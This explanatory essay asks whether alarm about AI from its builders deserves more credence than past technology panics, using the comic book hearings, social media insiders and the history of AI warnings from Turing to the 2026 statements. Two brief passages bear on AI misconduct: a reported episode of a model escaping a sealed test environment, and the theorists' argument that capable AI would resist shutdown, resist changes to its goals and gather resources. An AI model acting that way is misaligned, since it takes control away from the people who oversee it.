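# Technologists rather than moralists as the source of alarm about AI

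## What the contrast claims, and how to test a warning

Many people who research and build artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers call a danger on that scale an existential risk. Warnings about new technologies have usually come from clergy, parents, journalists and campaigners. The word "moralist" fits such critics, who object to a technology on behalf of morals, children or social order without having built it. A "builder" is someone who researches or develops the technology. People disagree about whether alarm about AI comes from builders to an unusual degree, and whether that would be a reason to believe it more.

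The disagreement sharpened in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused both that company and OpenAI, his earlier employer, of "gambling with our lives". Both are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for labs and countries to cooperate on the pace of development.

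### Past panics and the builders' reply

Sceptics answer that people have panicked over new technology before. In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a "moral panic" and a "social contagion", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Magid (2024), in *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, compared a 2023 statement on extinction, which several computer scientists had signed, with Socrates's complaint against writing. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis, then a senior vice president at the Washington think tank CSIS, described AI as "the latest in a series of panics" and listed famine, overpopulation and peak oil among the catastrophes that never came. *Existential Risk?*, a letter from the AI teaching company DeepLearning.AI, endorses the comparison from within the field, with examples that include fears that elevators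 caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies.

Sociologists supplied the vocabulary for this charge. Howard Becker, in *Outsiders* (1963), gave the name "moral entrepreneur" to a person or group that campaigns for the public to recognise something as a social evil and for the authorities to control it. Stanley Cohen, in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), studied the British reaction to seaside fights between mods and rockers, two youth groups. A moral panic, in the sense that grew out of Cohen's work, is a burst of public alarm, out of proportion to the threat, about a group or thing that people see as endangering society's values. In Cohen's account, editors, bishops and politicians lead the outcry, but accredited experts also offer diagnoses and remedies. An alarm can therefore be a moral panic even when experts raise it, and a psychiatrist led the American campaign against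 comic books.

Disproportion is part of that definition. Anyone who calls the fear of AI a moral panic has already assumed that the danger is smaller than the fear, and cannot then use the label as evidence that the danger is small. If most past alarms over technology proved false, however, that history is some reason to expect the same of a new one.

How good a reason this is depends on which alarms are counted. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) cites the prediction after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau's declaration in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. These examples help the sceptics less than they first seem to, because the people named are an ambassador, a novelist, a historian and a political scientist, none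 of whom had designed a gas shell or a bomb. As far as they go, the examples fit the contrast between builders and outsiders rather well.

The other side relies on that contrast. An early version of its reply came in December 2015, after the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, nominated AI "alarmists" for its yearly Luddite Award. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, answered that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda under attack. They added that the charge would also cover Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the computer age who had pointed to problems with machines more capable than people. If such people are Luddites, they wrote, "the word has lost its meaning". The alarmists still won the award, with 27% of a public vote. In ITIF's announcement (ITIF, 2016),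 its president, Robert Atkinson, granted that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were "pioneers of science and technology" but said they had done the public a disservice. So the two sides hardly disagreed about who was giving the warnings. Russell and Tegmark had shown that the people giving them did not hate technology, but not that they were right about it.

By 2026 the reply had reached politicians. According to Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the US senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say this. That is a weak version, since experts can be wrong. A stronger one would run as follows:

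1. The alarms over earlier technologies that proved false came mainly from people who had not built those technologies and did not understand them well.
2. The alarm about AI comes in large part from people who research and build AI.
3. Builders know more than outsiders about what their technology can do and how it fails, and they stand to lose money, standing or work if the public takes fright.
4. People with that knowledge and those incentives are more likely to warn when a danger is real than when it is not.
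5. The builders' alarm therefore makes it more probable that AI is dangerous, and the record of earlier false alarms is a poorer guide to AI than to an invention that only outsiders fear.

A person could accept this conclusion and still think the risk of AI killing anyone is remote. The conclusion is also separate from an argument about stakes that is often made alongside it. In December 2026, according to TMZ's *Bernie Sanders Warns A.I. Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), Sanders called the possibility too serious to ignore even if the experts turn out to be wrong. That is a view about how to act on a small probability, and it doesn't depend on who gives the warning.

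All four premises are open to challenge. The second needs numbers, because AI builders disagree with one another. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, two academic AI researchers and a Google vice president, argue that the focus on extinction draws attention away from harms that AI does now. Some of the most famous people to warn about AI, including Hawking, never built it. The third premise combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about incentive, and critics have challenged both.

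### Three readings of the builders' alarm

On the knowledge reading, builders warn because their work shows them something that outsiders miss. In ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, David Moschella writes that he first assumed the signers of the 2023 statement must be seeing something he did not. He then followed their media appearances and heard only familiar fears, a surprising number of them about student essays. Ball has a similar complaint about Coxon. When CNN asked for the path to extinction, Coxon pointed to a recent episode in which an OpenAI model had got out of a sealed test environment and into another company's platform. Ball writes that he could have made up that story without any inside knowledge. These objections count more against the idea that builders hold secret facts than against the idea that they have better judgement, since a mechanic may understand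 an engine noise that the driver hears but can't interpret.

On the hype reading, builders warn about AI because they benefit from doing so. Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity*, "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." A technology that could end civilisation must be powerful, and a powerful technology attracts buyers and investors. Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, sees a political benefit too. He argues in RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) that catastrophic talk gives companies cover to resist oversight, because if only developers can understand AI, only developers can regulate it. Andreessen allowed for a mixture of motives. Using names that go back to American Prohibition, he called the true believers in a ban "Baptists" and the people who take advantage of the fear "Bootleggers".

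A third reading accepts that the builders are sincere but still discounts what they say, because it treats their alarm as the product of a social process. People pick up beliefs from their colleagues, from the causes they join and from whatever wins attention, and a belief can spread in these ways whether or not it is true. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good), starts by granting that the experts speak in good faith and then asks what else could explain their conviction. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) suggests that pioneers who spent years defending the promise of AI against doubters now appear "deeply invested" in the idea that their creations have no limit. Lewis thinks competition for attention has produced a cycle of warnings that feeds itself. Ball writes in *We’re all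 going to die, but not from AI* that the companies cultivated a myth of their own genius so successfully that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

The three readings can apply to different people, or all to the same person. A chief executive may know a great deal about AI, profit from warning about it and have learned to do so from friends. Buccino moves between readings in a single article, from the warners' vanity to how their warnings benefit their employers. Showing that some warnings are hype doesn't show that all of them are, so each person, or at least each group, has to be judged on separate evidence.

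### What the source of a warning can show

The origin of a claim cannot settle whether it is true. Philosophers call assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy, and both camps come close to it. They would commit it if they took a Nobel laureate's fear as proof that AI is dangerous, or a company's profit from fear as proof that it is safe. A listener who could fully follow the technical arguments would have little need to know about the people who make them.

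Most listeners cannot, and for them such facts are evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explains why in *Experts* (2001), a paper on how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. He imagines a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child matters a good deal to the hearer, though it doesn't change whether the proposition is true. In another example, a driver sits in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The critics of the AI alarm are in effect comparing the builders to the blindfolded speaker, at least when the builders talk about the fate of humanity rather than software.

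Goldman names five sources of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice can start with the experts' arguments but cannot check many of the steps, which Goldman calls esoteric. The novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's evidence and gets no rebuttals in return, that weakly suggests superior expertise, since a polished debater can give the same impression. Ball's remark that nobody seems curious how Hubinger arrived at his 10% is a complaint that people have hardly looked at the arguments.

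Agreement among experts is easy to count, but a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman warns about a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's own word. The second expert doesn't have to be completely independent of the first. It is enough to have looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons, with some chance of finding any there were.

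Third-party appraisal includes degrees, positions and prizes. Sanders relied on it when he cited Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel prize for work on AI and also warns of extinction. But a credential applies to a particular field. Ball objects that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and it is fair to ask whether a prize for making neural networks learn qualifies someone to forecast what societies will do with them.

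On interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. That gap could appear without anyone lying. The drug companies had an interest in praising their product, whereas a builder who warns about AI is, at least on the surface, criticising their own. People usually give extra trust to a statement against interest, one that harms the person who makes it. On the hype reading, the builders' warnings are not statements against interest. Goldman thinks a bias shared by an entire field is harder to deal with than a financial stake, because a novice who consults more members of the field will only meet more of the same bias.

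Track record may be the best source of the five, in Goldman's view, because a prediction that only an expert can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, which anyone there will be able to confirm by looking up. The historian Rutger Bregman centres his case on track record in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), arguing that the worried forecasters were right about AI's progress for a decade while the scoffers were repeatedly wrong. The successes he describes concern what AI would be able to do, which leaves open whether forecasts of catastrophe will be as accurate. Forecasts of extinction are also hard to score. Mueller points out that if humanity is still here in ten years, those who gave a 10% chance of doom can say they were "90 percent right".

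### How far a warning should move a listener

Goldman puts the weight of testimony in terms of probability, using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. In the form that is easiest to use, it says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a listener gives the danger before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real.

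To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener starts with a 10% probability that a technology is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a builder would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3, so a warning raises the odds to 3 to 9 and the probability from 10% to 25%. Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 such technologies, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. Builders would warn about 60 of the dangerous ones and 180 of the safe ones, so 60 of the 240 warnings, or 25%, would be correct.

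Silence is also evidence. The builder stays silent with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not, a ratio of one half, so silence lowers the listener's probability of danger from 10% to about 5%. If silence lowers that probability, a warning must raise it, so a sceptic who considers the builders' warnings worthless but would have found their silence reassuring is inconsistent.

The three readings can be stated as claims about the likelihood ratio. If builders warn because of what they know, the ratio is well above 1. If they would warn in any case, because it benefits them or because everyone around them does, the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 10%. The ratio could drop below 1 if companies emphasized the danger mainly when they did not believe in it and kept quiet when they did. Sincerity is not a term in the formula, so a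 warning from an honest builder who would have been just as frightened of a harmless technology is no evidence of danger.

The comparison with past panics bears on the other term, the prior. Someone who lists false alarms is arguing for low starting odds, and someone who replies that the builders are worried is arguing for a high ratio, so both can be right. But the prior cannot be zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* proposes that estimates of the threat start from the historical rate of human extinction, which is zero, and zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero, however good the evidence. If the prior is very low but above zero, a single warning has a small effect. A listener who starts at 1 in 1,000 and hears the builder in the example ends up at about 0.3%.

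## Who raised the alarm over earlier technologies

Sceptics who argue for low starting odds take most of their examples of false alarms from new media, such as novels, films and recorded music. The usual reply is that outsiders raised those alarms. The American campaign against comic books, at its height from 1948 to 1954, is a good test of that reply because a Senate subcommittee heard both sides under oath, and researchers have been able to read the chief accuser's private case notes since 2010.

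### Parents, churches and newspapers

Comic books cost ten cents each. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) put their average monthly circulation at 68 million copies in 1953, four times the 1940 figure, and estimated that about a fifth of the output dealt with crime and horror. Sterling North, the literary editor of the *Chicago Daily News*, attacked comics as early as 1940, and according to the website Europe Comics, critics like him taught the public to think of comics as strictly for children. Another critic, John Mason Brown, called comics "the marijuana of the nursery" in a 1948 radio broadcast.

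Churches and schools did much of the organising against comic books. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Comic Book Censorship 1948-1955* describes how a Catholic group, the National Organization for Decent Literature, urged parishes in 1947 to send committees to local shops every two weeks with a list of titles that a panel of 150 mothers had judged harmful. In Binghamton, New York, Catholic students prompted by a message from their bishop persuaded 35 retailers to drop objectionable titles, then burned a pile of comics behind their school. The national parent-teacher congress and the largest teachers' association supported legal bans. Los Angeles passed the first in September 1948, and by the end of the year fifty cities had some kind of comics law.

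*The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022) lists burglary, torture, murder and the theft of a plane among the juvenile crimes that newspapers linked to comics. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, warned that lurid comics might corrupt "susceptible" children. The Nevada legislature petitioned for national action as early as 1948 (Comics Forum, 2013), but the Senate subcommittee did not hold its famous hearings on comics until April and June 1954, after parents had sent it a great deal of mail. None of these campaigners made comic books, so up to this point the case fits the contrast between builders and outsiders.

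### The psychiatrist and his case notes

The most prominent voice in the campaign against comic books, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, is harder to class as a moralist. *Testimony of Dr. Frederic Wertham* (1954) opens with a long list of his credentials, including twenty years as a senior psychiatrist in New York's city hospitals, a textbook on the brain and the first National Research Council fellowship awarded to a psychiatrist. He was not a prude either. The First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that he testified in defence of a nudist magazine in 1948, and that his evidence on the psychological harm of segregation was part of the litigation that ended in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

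Wertham told the senators that Hitler was "a beginner compared to the comic-book industry", but his central claim was more careful than his reputation suggests. He said that nobody who knew this kind of clinical research would call comic books the only cause of juvenile delinquency. He considered them "an important contributing factor in many cases", and thought normal children were most at risk. He called the matter a public-health problem and wanted to stop shops from selling crime comics to children under 15.

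Hastings writes that most experts disagreed with Wertham. Frederic Thrasher, a professor who studied delinquency, argued in 1949 that neither Wertham nor anyone else had produced acceptable evidence that comics did or did not cause it. Most of the experts surveyed by the Senate Judiciary Committee thought comics were unlikely to make a well-adjusted child delinquent, but there was substantial agreement that they might encourage children who were already disturbed or delinquent. Without waiting for better research, the senators declared that the country should not take "the calculated risk" of mass-producing such comics for children. Like Sanders's remark about AI, this was an argument from stakes, so the senators did not have to decide whether Wertham was right.

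Nobody outside Fredric Wertham's circle could check his cases for more than half a century. After the Library of Congress made his papers widely available in 2010, Carol Tilley, who taught library science at the University of Illinois, looked for the many letters from librarians he had mentioned and found perhaps a dozen. She then compared his notes with *Seduction of the Innocent*, his 1954 book for the public about the harm of comic books, and published the results in 2012.

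The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.’d comic book industry* describes three of the cases. In his book, Wertham presents a 13-year-old boy on probation for sexually abusing another boy as a special devotee of Batman, but his notes show that the boy preferred Superman, war comics and *Crime Does Not Pay*, and that the other boy had earlier assaulted him. Wertham divided the words of a 15-year-old named Carlisle among what seem to be five different boys, and left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from the movies. He blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old girl, Dorothy, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had a reading disability and had run away from home. He had never met her, because she was a colleague's patient.

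Tilley concluded that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence" (quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric*), though in a first-person account for Boing Boing (2013) she wrote that some of the evidence was unadulterated. Her work does not show that comics were harmless, so it leaves the scientific question about where Thrasher had left it in 1949. There is also no clear evidence that the wave of juvenile crime blamed on comics ever took place.

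A newspaper reader of 1954 who applied Goldman's five tests to Wertham would have found his credentials excellent. He also appeared to have fewer conflicts of interest than his opponents. He swore that nobody had subsidised his study and that he had never taken a fee for speaking about comics, although he did have a book to sell. The Child Study Association, which reviewed comics for parents, had accepted donations from a major publisher, and its adviser on comics, Josette Frank, drew a salary from the same firm. Wertham's response to criticism was a better guide than his credentials or the money. Thrasher had asked for proper research data in 1949, and Wertham had still not published the statistical details of his study when the Senate report appeared in 1955.

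Wertham fits the role of the "socially accredited experts" in Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics. Such accreditation depends on standing and can long outlast the evidence for an expert's claims. The National Archives' *Congress Investigates*, a set of worksheets for schools, labels Wertham a "medical expert on children". Cohen studied the mods and rockers, whom nobody had designed or manufactured, so his account has no role for a builder and can't show whether a builder's alarm would count for more.

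The experts who joined the campaign against comics knew about children, health or crime. Those were the right fields, because the question was how reading comics affects children, and knowing how to draw or print them doesn't answer it. The first premise of the builders' argument is that false alarms came from people who had not built the technology and did not understand it well. That is only half right here, since Wertham had not built comic books but had as much relevant training as anyone in the dispute.

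### What the makers said

The people who made comic books mostly defended them. William Gaines, who published *The Haunt of Fear* and other horror titles, asked to appear before the subcommittee. In the *Testimony of William M. Gaines* (1954), he said that he was the first American publisher of horror comics, that he was proud of them, and that no comic had ever ruined anyone. He also told the senators that he tested his stories on children, but when pressed he explained that he gave them to his friends' children and asked whether they had enjoyed them and guessed the ending. He had not tested how the stories affected children, so his assurance that comics did no harm rested on less evidence than Wertham's claim that they did. He readily agreed that he was in business partly for profit.

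Walt Kelly, who drew the newspaper strip *Pogo*, came closest to being a maker who raised the alarm. He had worked in comic books in the early 1940s and was president of the National Cartoonists Society. According to the *Testimony of Walt Kelly* (1954), he thought it "entirely possible" for crime and horror comics to contain something harmful, and said that they sometimes served as "the juvenile delinquents' handbooks", although he did not think delinquency started with them. But Kelly was criticising other people's work. His society opposed any new censorship law, and he doubted that its members drew such comics. D23's *Walt and the Great Comic Book Controversy* quotes a statement from that April in which Walt Disney similarly objected to condemning a whole field "because a minority publishes trash".

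Some of the writers and cartoonists may have been privately uneasy about their work. Wertham testified that many of them were decent people who "would much rather do something else". He was not a neutral witness, and Kelly contradicted him the same afternoon, saying that artists who disliked what a publisher wanted could leave the business. None of the artists who drew the horror titles testified, so the hearings don't establish how they felt.

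The industry eventually restricted itself, which might look like an admission. Publishers first tried in 1948, with a six-point code. Only twelve major publishers joined, and by 1950 nobody was reviewing the comics, though the seal of approval stayed on the covers. The second Comics Code, which a new trade association adopted in October 1954, was enforced. It banned vampires, ghouls and the word "horror" in titles, and required that good always triumph over evil. In December, its administrator, a former New York magistrate, told reporters that his staff had rejected 126 stories and 5,656 drawings in the first 285 comics they examined. Gaines gave up his crime and horror titles.

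Yet the preamble to the Code praises comic book makers for having "done a commendable job in the past". The publishers never announced that they had found a danger in their own product. They accepted the Code under pressure from hostile newspapers, nervous distributors and the threat of legislation, so their acceptance shows little about what they believed.

### Makers who turned critic

Much the same kinds of people raise the alarm in histories of other media. Grady's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* surveys alarms over printed books, recorded sound and film. Those raising them include a fifteenth-century abbot who defended hand-copying against the printing press, a Danish minister of justice who worried in 1907 about crime on screen, and a Heidelberg physician who in 1927 blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Inventors appear in Grady's scheme mainly at the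 beginning, when few other people know of the new tool and fears are low.

Grady is arguing against new regulation of AI, and the survey covers only panics that died down. It also shows that some critics were not clearly insiders or outsiders. The composer John Philip Sousa attacked recorded music, and in 1942 the American Federation of Musicians banned its members from making records. These people knew a great deal about music and something about recording. But recording threatened their livelihoods, which gave them an incentive to exaggerate that its inventor would not have had.

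A few inventors did criticize what had become of their inventions. Lee de Forest, who liked to call himself the father of radio, invented the Audion, the three-electrode vacuum tube that made it possible to amplify radio signals. In 1946 he wrote an open letter to the National Association of Broadcasters, asking what they had done with his child. He had hoped that radio would bring culture and fine music to the public, but they had filled it with jive, boogie-woogie and advertising. De Forest was complaining about the content of broadcasts rather than the technology, and an inventor has no more authority on that subject than any other listener.

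The social media insiders who spoke out from 2017 are a harder case. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said at a public event in November 2017 that the company's founders had asked themselves how to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible. Likes and comments were part of the answer because they gave users a small reward for coming back. Parker called this "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology" and said the founders had understood that and gone ahead. Tristan Harris, a product designer at Google, had given colleagues a presentation about distraction in 2013. After leaving the company, he compared checking a phone to playing a slot machine, and in 2018 he helped found the Center for Humane Technology to campaign for different designs.

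Unlike de Forest, Parker and Harris were talking about how the product works. Grady calls such people "Prodigal Tech Bros", executives who have something like a religious awakening and then reinvent themselves as experts on taming their old industry. That may be fair comment on some of their careers, but it doesn't refute Parker's description of what Facebook's founders were trying to do, which he was in a good position to know as the company's founding president. He knew much less about the results, and was no better informed about the effect on children than Gaines had been about the effect of horror comics. "God only knows what it's doing to our children's brains," he said at the same event.

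The harm that Parker and Harris described also came from products that held people's attention, as their designers intended. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, came closer to warning of a system that did something its makers had not planned. In 2018 he argued publicly that YouTube's recommendation software, which he had helped build, favoured divisive and conspiratorial videos because they kept people watching.

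The contrast therefore holds in a narrower form. Experts, some of them eminent, joined past panics over media, but builders seldom warned of what their own systems might do. Such warnings are easier to find outside the media, among the atomic scientists and the biologists who first recombined DNA. Thomas Edison also warned about electricity, but he was attacking a rival's alternating current. The narrower contrast supports builders' warnings less than it might seem to. If builders hardly ever joined the media panics, the collapse of those panics doesn't show whether builders' warnings are reliable.

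## Who raised the alarm about AI, from 1951 to 2026

Fear of intelligent machines is older than computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, asked in a letter to a newspaper what sort of creature would succeed humans as master of the earth. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* recounts that he expected a hostile successor and wanted people to destroy every machine. Butler was a satirist with no special knowledge of engineering, but Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both referred to him when they wrote about machines taking control.

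### Turing, Wiener and Good

In May 1951 Turing, who had designed one of the first electronic computers, told BBC radio listeners that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In another talk from about the same time he said, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

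It is hard to tell how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, called the passage "comic-strip stuff" in 2004, while other scholars think Turing was making a serious argument despite the jokes. Turing did not suggest that anyone stop work on such machines, and he reserved his mockery for the intellectuals who would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs.

The Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson criticized thinking machines on moral grounds. In a 1949 lecture he complained that the idea of machine-like thought "erodes religious beliefs that have been mainstays of social conduct". He was defending human dignity against the comparison of people with machines. He did not fear that machines would outthink people, because he did not believe they could think. Religious critics of AI still often start from a concern for human dignity.

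Wiener, a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made a fuller case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with a checkers program at IBM that kept a record of past games and used it to change how much weight it gave to features of a position, such as the number of pieces gained or lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that a machine can go beyond the limits of its designer and may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only when it is too late to intervene.

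Wiener thought the danger lay in the instructions people give machines. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation. He concluded that people must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

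Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and can only carry out what people have put into it. In this first public argument of its kind, Samuel rejected the alarm that a distinguished outsider to the project had drawn from his program.

Wiener had been uneasy for years. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he describes the moral position of the field's creators as "to say the least, not very comfortable". He thought they could not suppress the new techniques, because anyone who withdrew would only leave the work to less responsible people. Founders of frontier labs have since given much the same reason for building something they fear.

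I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on breaking German codes, supplied the idea of runaway improvement. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) considered a machine able to design a better one. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

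Good's best-known version came six years later. He defined an ultraintelligent machine, now usually called superintelligence, as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good assumed that each improvement makes the next one easy enough for the process to speed up, but improvements might also become harder to find. Gizmodo was therefore too generous in calling the argument a "simple and elegant proof".

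In the first sentence of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine, so he was not trying to stop anyone from building one. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction".

### The theorists outside the field

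Few AI researchers pursued the subject over the next few decades, when their programs were too weak to make it seem urgent. It survived mainly in science fiction. *Machine Smart*, a review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in *Issues in Science and Technology*, lists the Talmud's golems, Isaac Asimov and the novelist Vernor Vinge as predecessors and adds, "Now philosophers have their turn."

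Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, did the most to turn scattered warnings into a worked-out case. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and at first he wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He changed his mind when he concluded that a superintelligent machine would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to give it those values. He spent the following years writing about that problem, often online. His institute never produced an important AI system.

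Their case starts from Bostrom's argument that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable machine could have almost any aim, even a trivial one such as making as many paper clips as possible. They argued that almost any aim gives a machine reasons to avoid being switched off, to prevent people from changing its aim and to gather resources. If Good's intelligence explosion also happens, the machine may become too powerful to correct before anyone notices that its aim was wrong. Wiener's problem of stating the right purpose then has to be solved before the machine is switched on. Bostrom acknowledged his debt to Good, writing in his book (available on Bookmate) that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of the explosion.

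None of this depends on how neural networks or any other kind of program works. People could therefore make the case before the relevant systems existed, and without ever having trained one. For the same reason, the case left open whether the systems companies would build would pursue goals in the way it assumed. The subtitle of Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* began "A philosopher worries", which fairly described where the worry was coming from at the time.

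Some builders also raised the alarm. In 2008, six years before Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an account of the drives that most advanced AI systems would share. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview on Yudkowsky's website LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Both men knew Yudkowsky's circle, so the theorists and builders were in contact.

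Stuart Russell made the case for alarm respectable among AI researchers. He is a professor at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard AI textbook, whose 2009 edition already discussed Yudkowsky's work. In 2014 he joined Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in an article warning against complacency about superintelligence. He also restated the argument in his colleagues' everyday terms. AI researchers usually gave a system a fixed objective to optimise, and Russell argued that this becomes dangerous as systems grow more capable, because people can't write down everything they care about. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to find out.

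Russell's support is the kind that Goldman thinks should count. Russell had the training to look for flaws in the argument, and he changed the parts he found inadequate, though he did not discover the danger independently.

### Five public statements

Public statements document the alarm from 2015 onward. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, organised three of the best known. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised another. Employees of AI companies signed the most recent, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

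| Date | Request | Is extinction mentioned? | Leaders of top labs among the signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | No | Founders of DeepMind |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Not by name | None from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
| May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Yes | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
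| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | Yes | None from those three labs |
| July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for tools that could pace AI development | No | Anthropic's chief executive; chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |

The 2015 letter was hardly an alarm. Its signers hoped for an end to disease and poverty, and their main demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It was mild enough that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, signed it. He has since ridiculed the fear that AI will cause human extinction. The letter's thousands of signatures are therefore not evidence of support for the view that AI may kill everyone.

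The March 2023 letter came two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model. The signers wanted every lab to stop training anything stronger for at least six months, which no lab did, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. They asked whether people should develop minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but they also wrote about propaganda and jobs. The signers included Russell; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks; Elon Musk; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the signers were asking for too little.

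In May 2023, a one-sentence statement made extinction a respectable subject. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, headed the list, followed by Yoshua Bengio. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so people could sign it whether they thought the risk was one in two or one in a thousand.

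The October 2025 statement was much more demanding. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it as part of a broader coalition that included people with no connection to AI research, such as Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry.

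*Pacing the Frontier* returned to having only builders as signatories, all of them employees of companies working at or near the frontier. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on July 28, the day it appeared, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and the lab Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Google's head of AI safety. Eight of the twenty names displayed first were from Anthropic.

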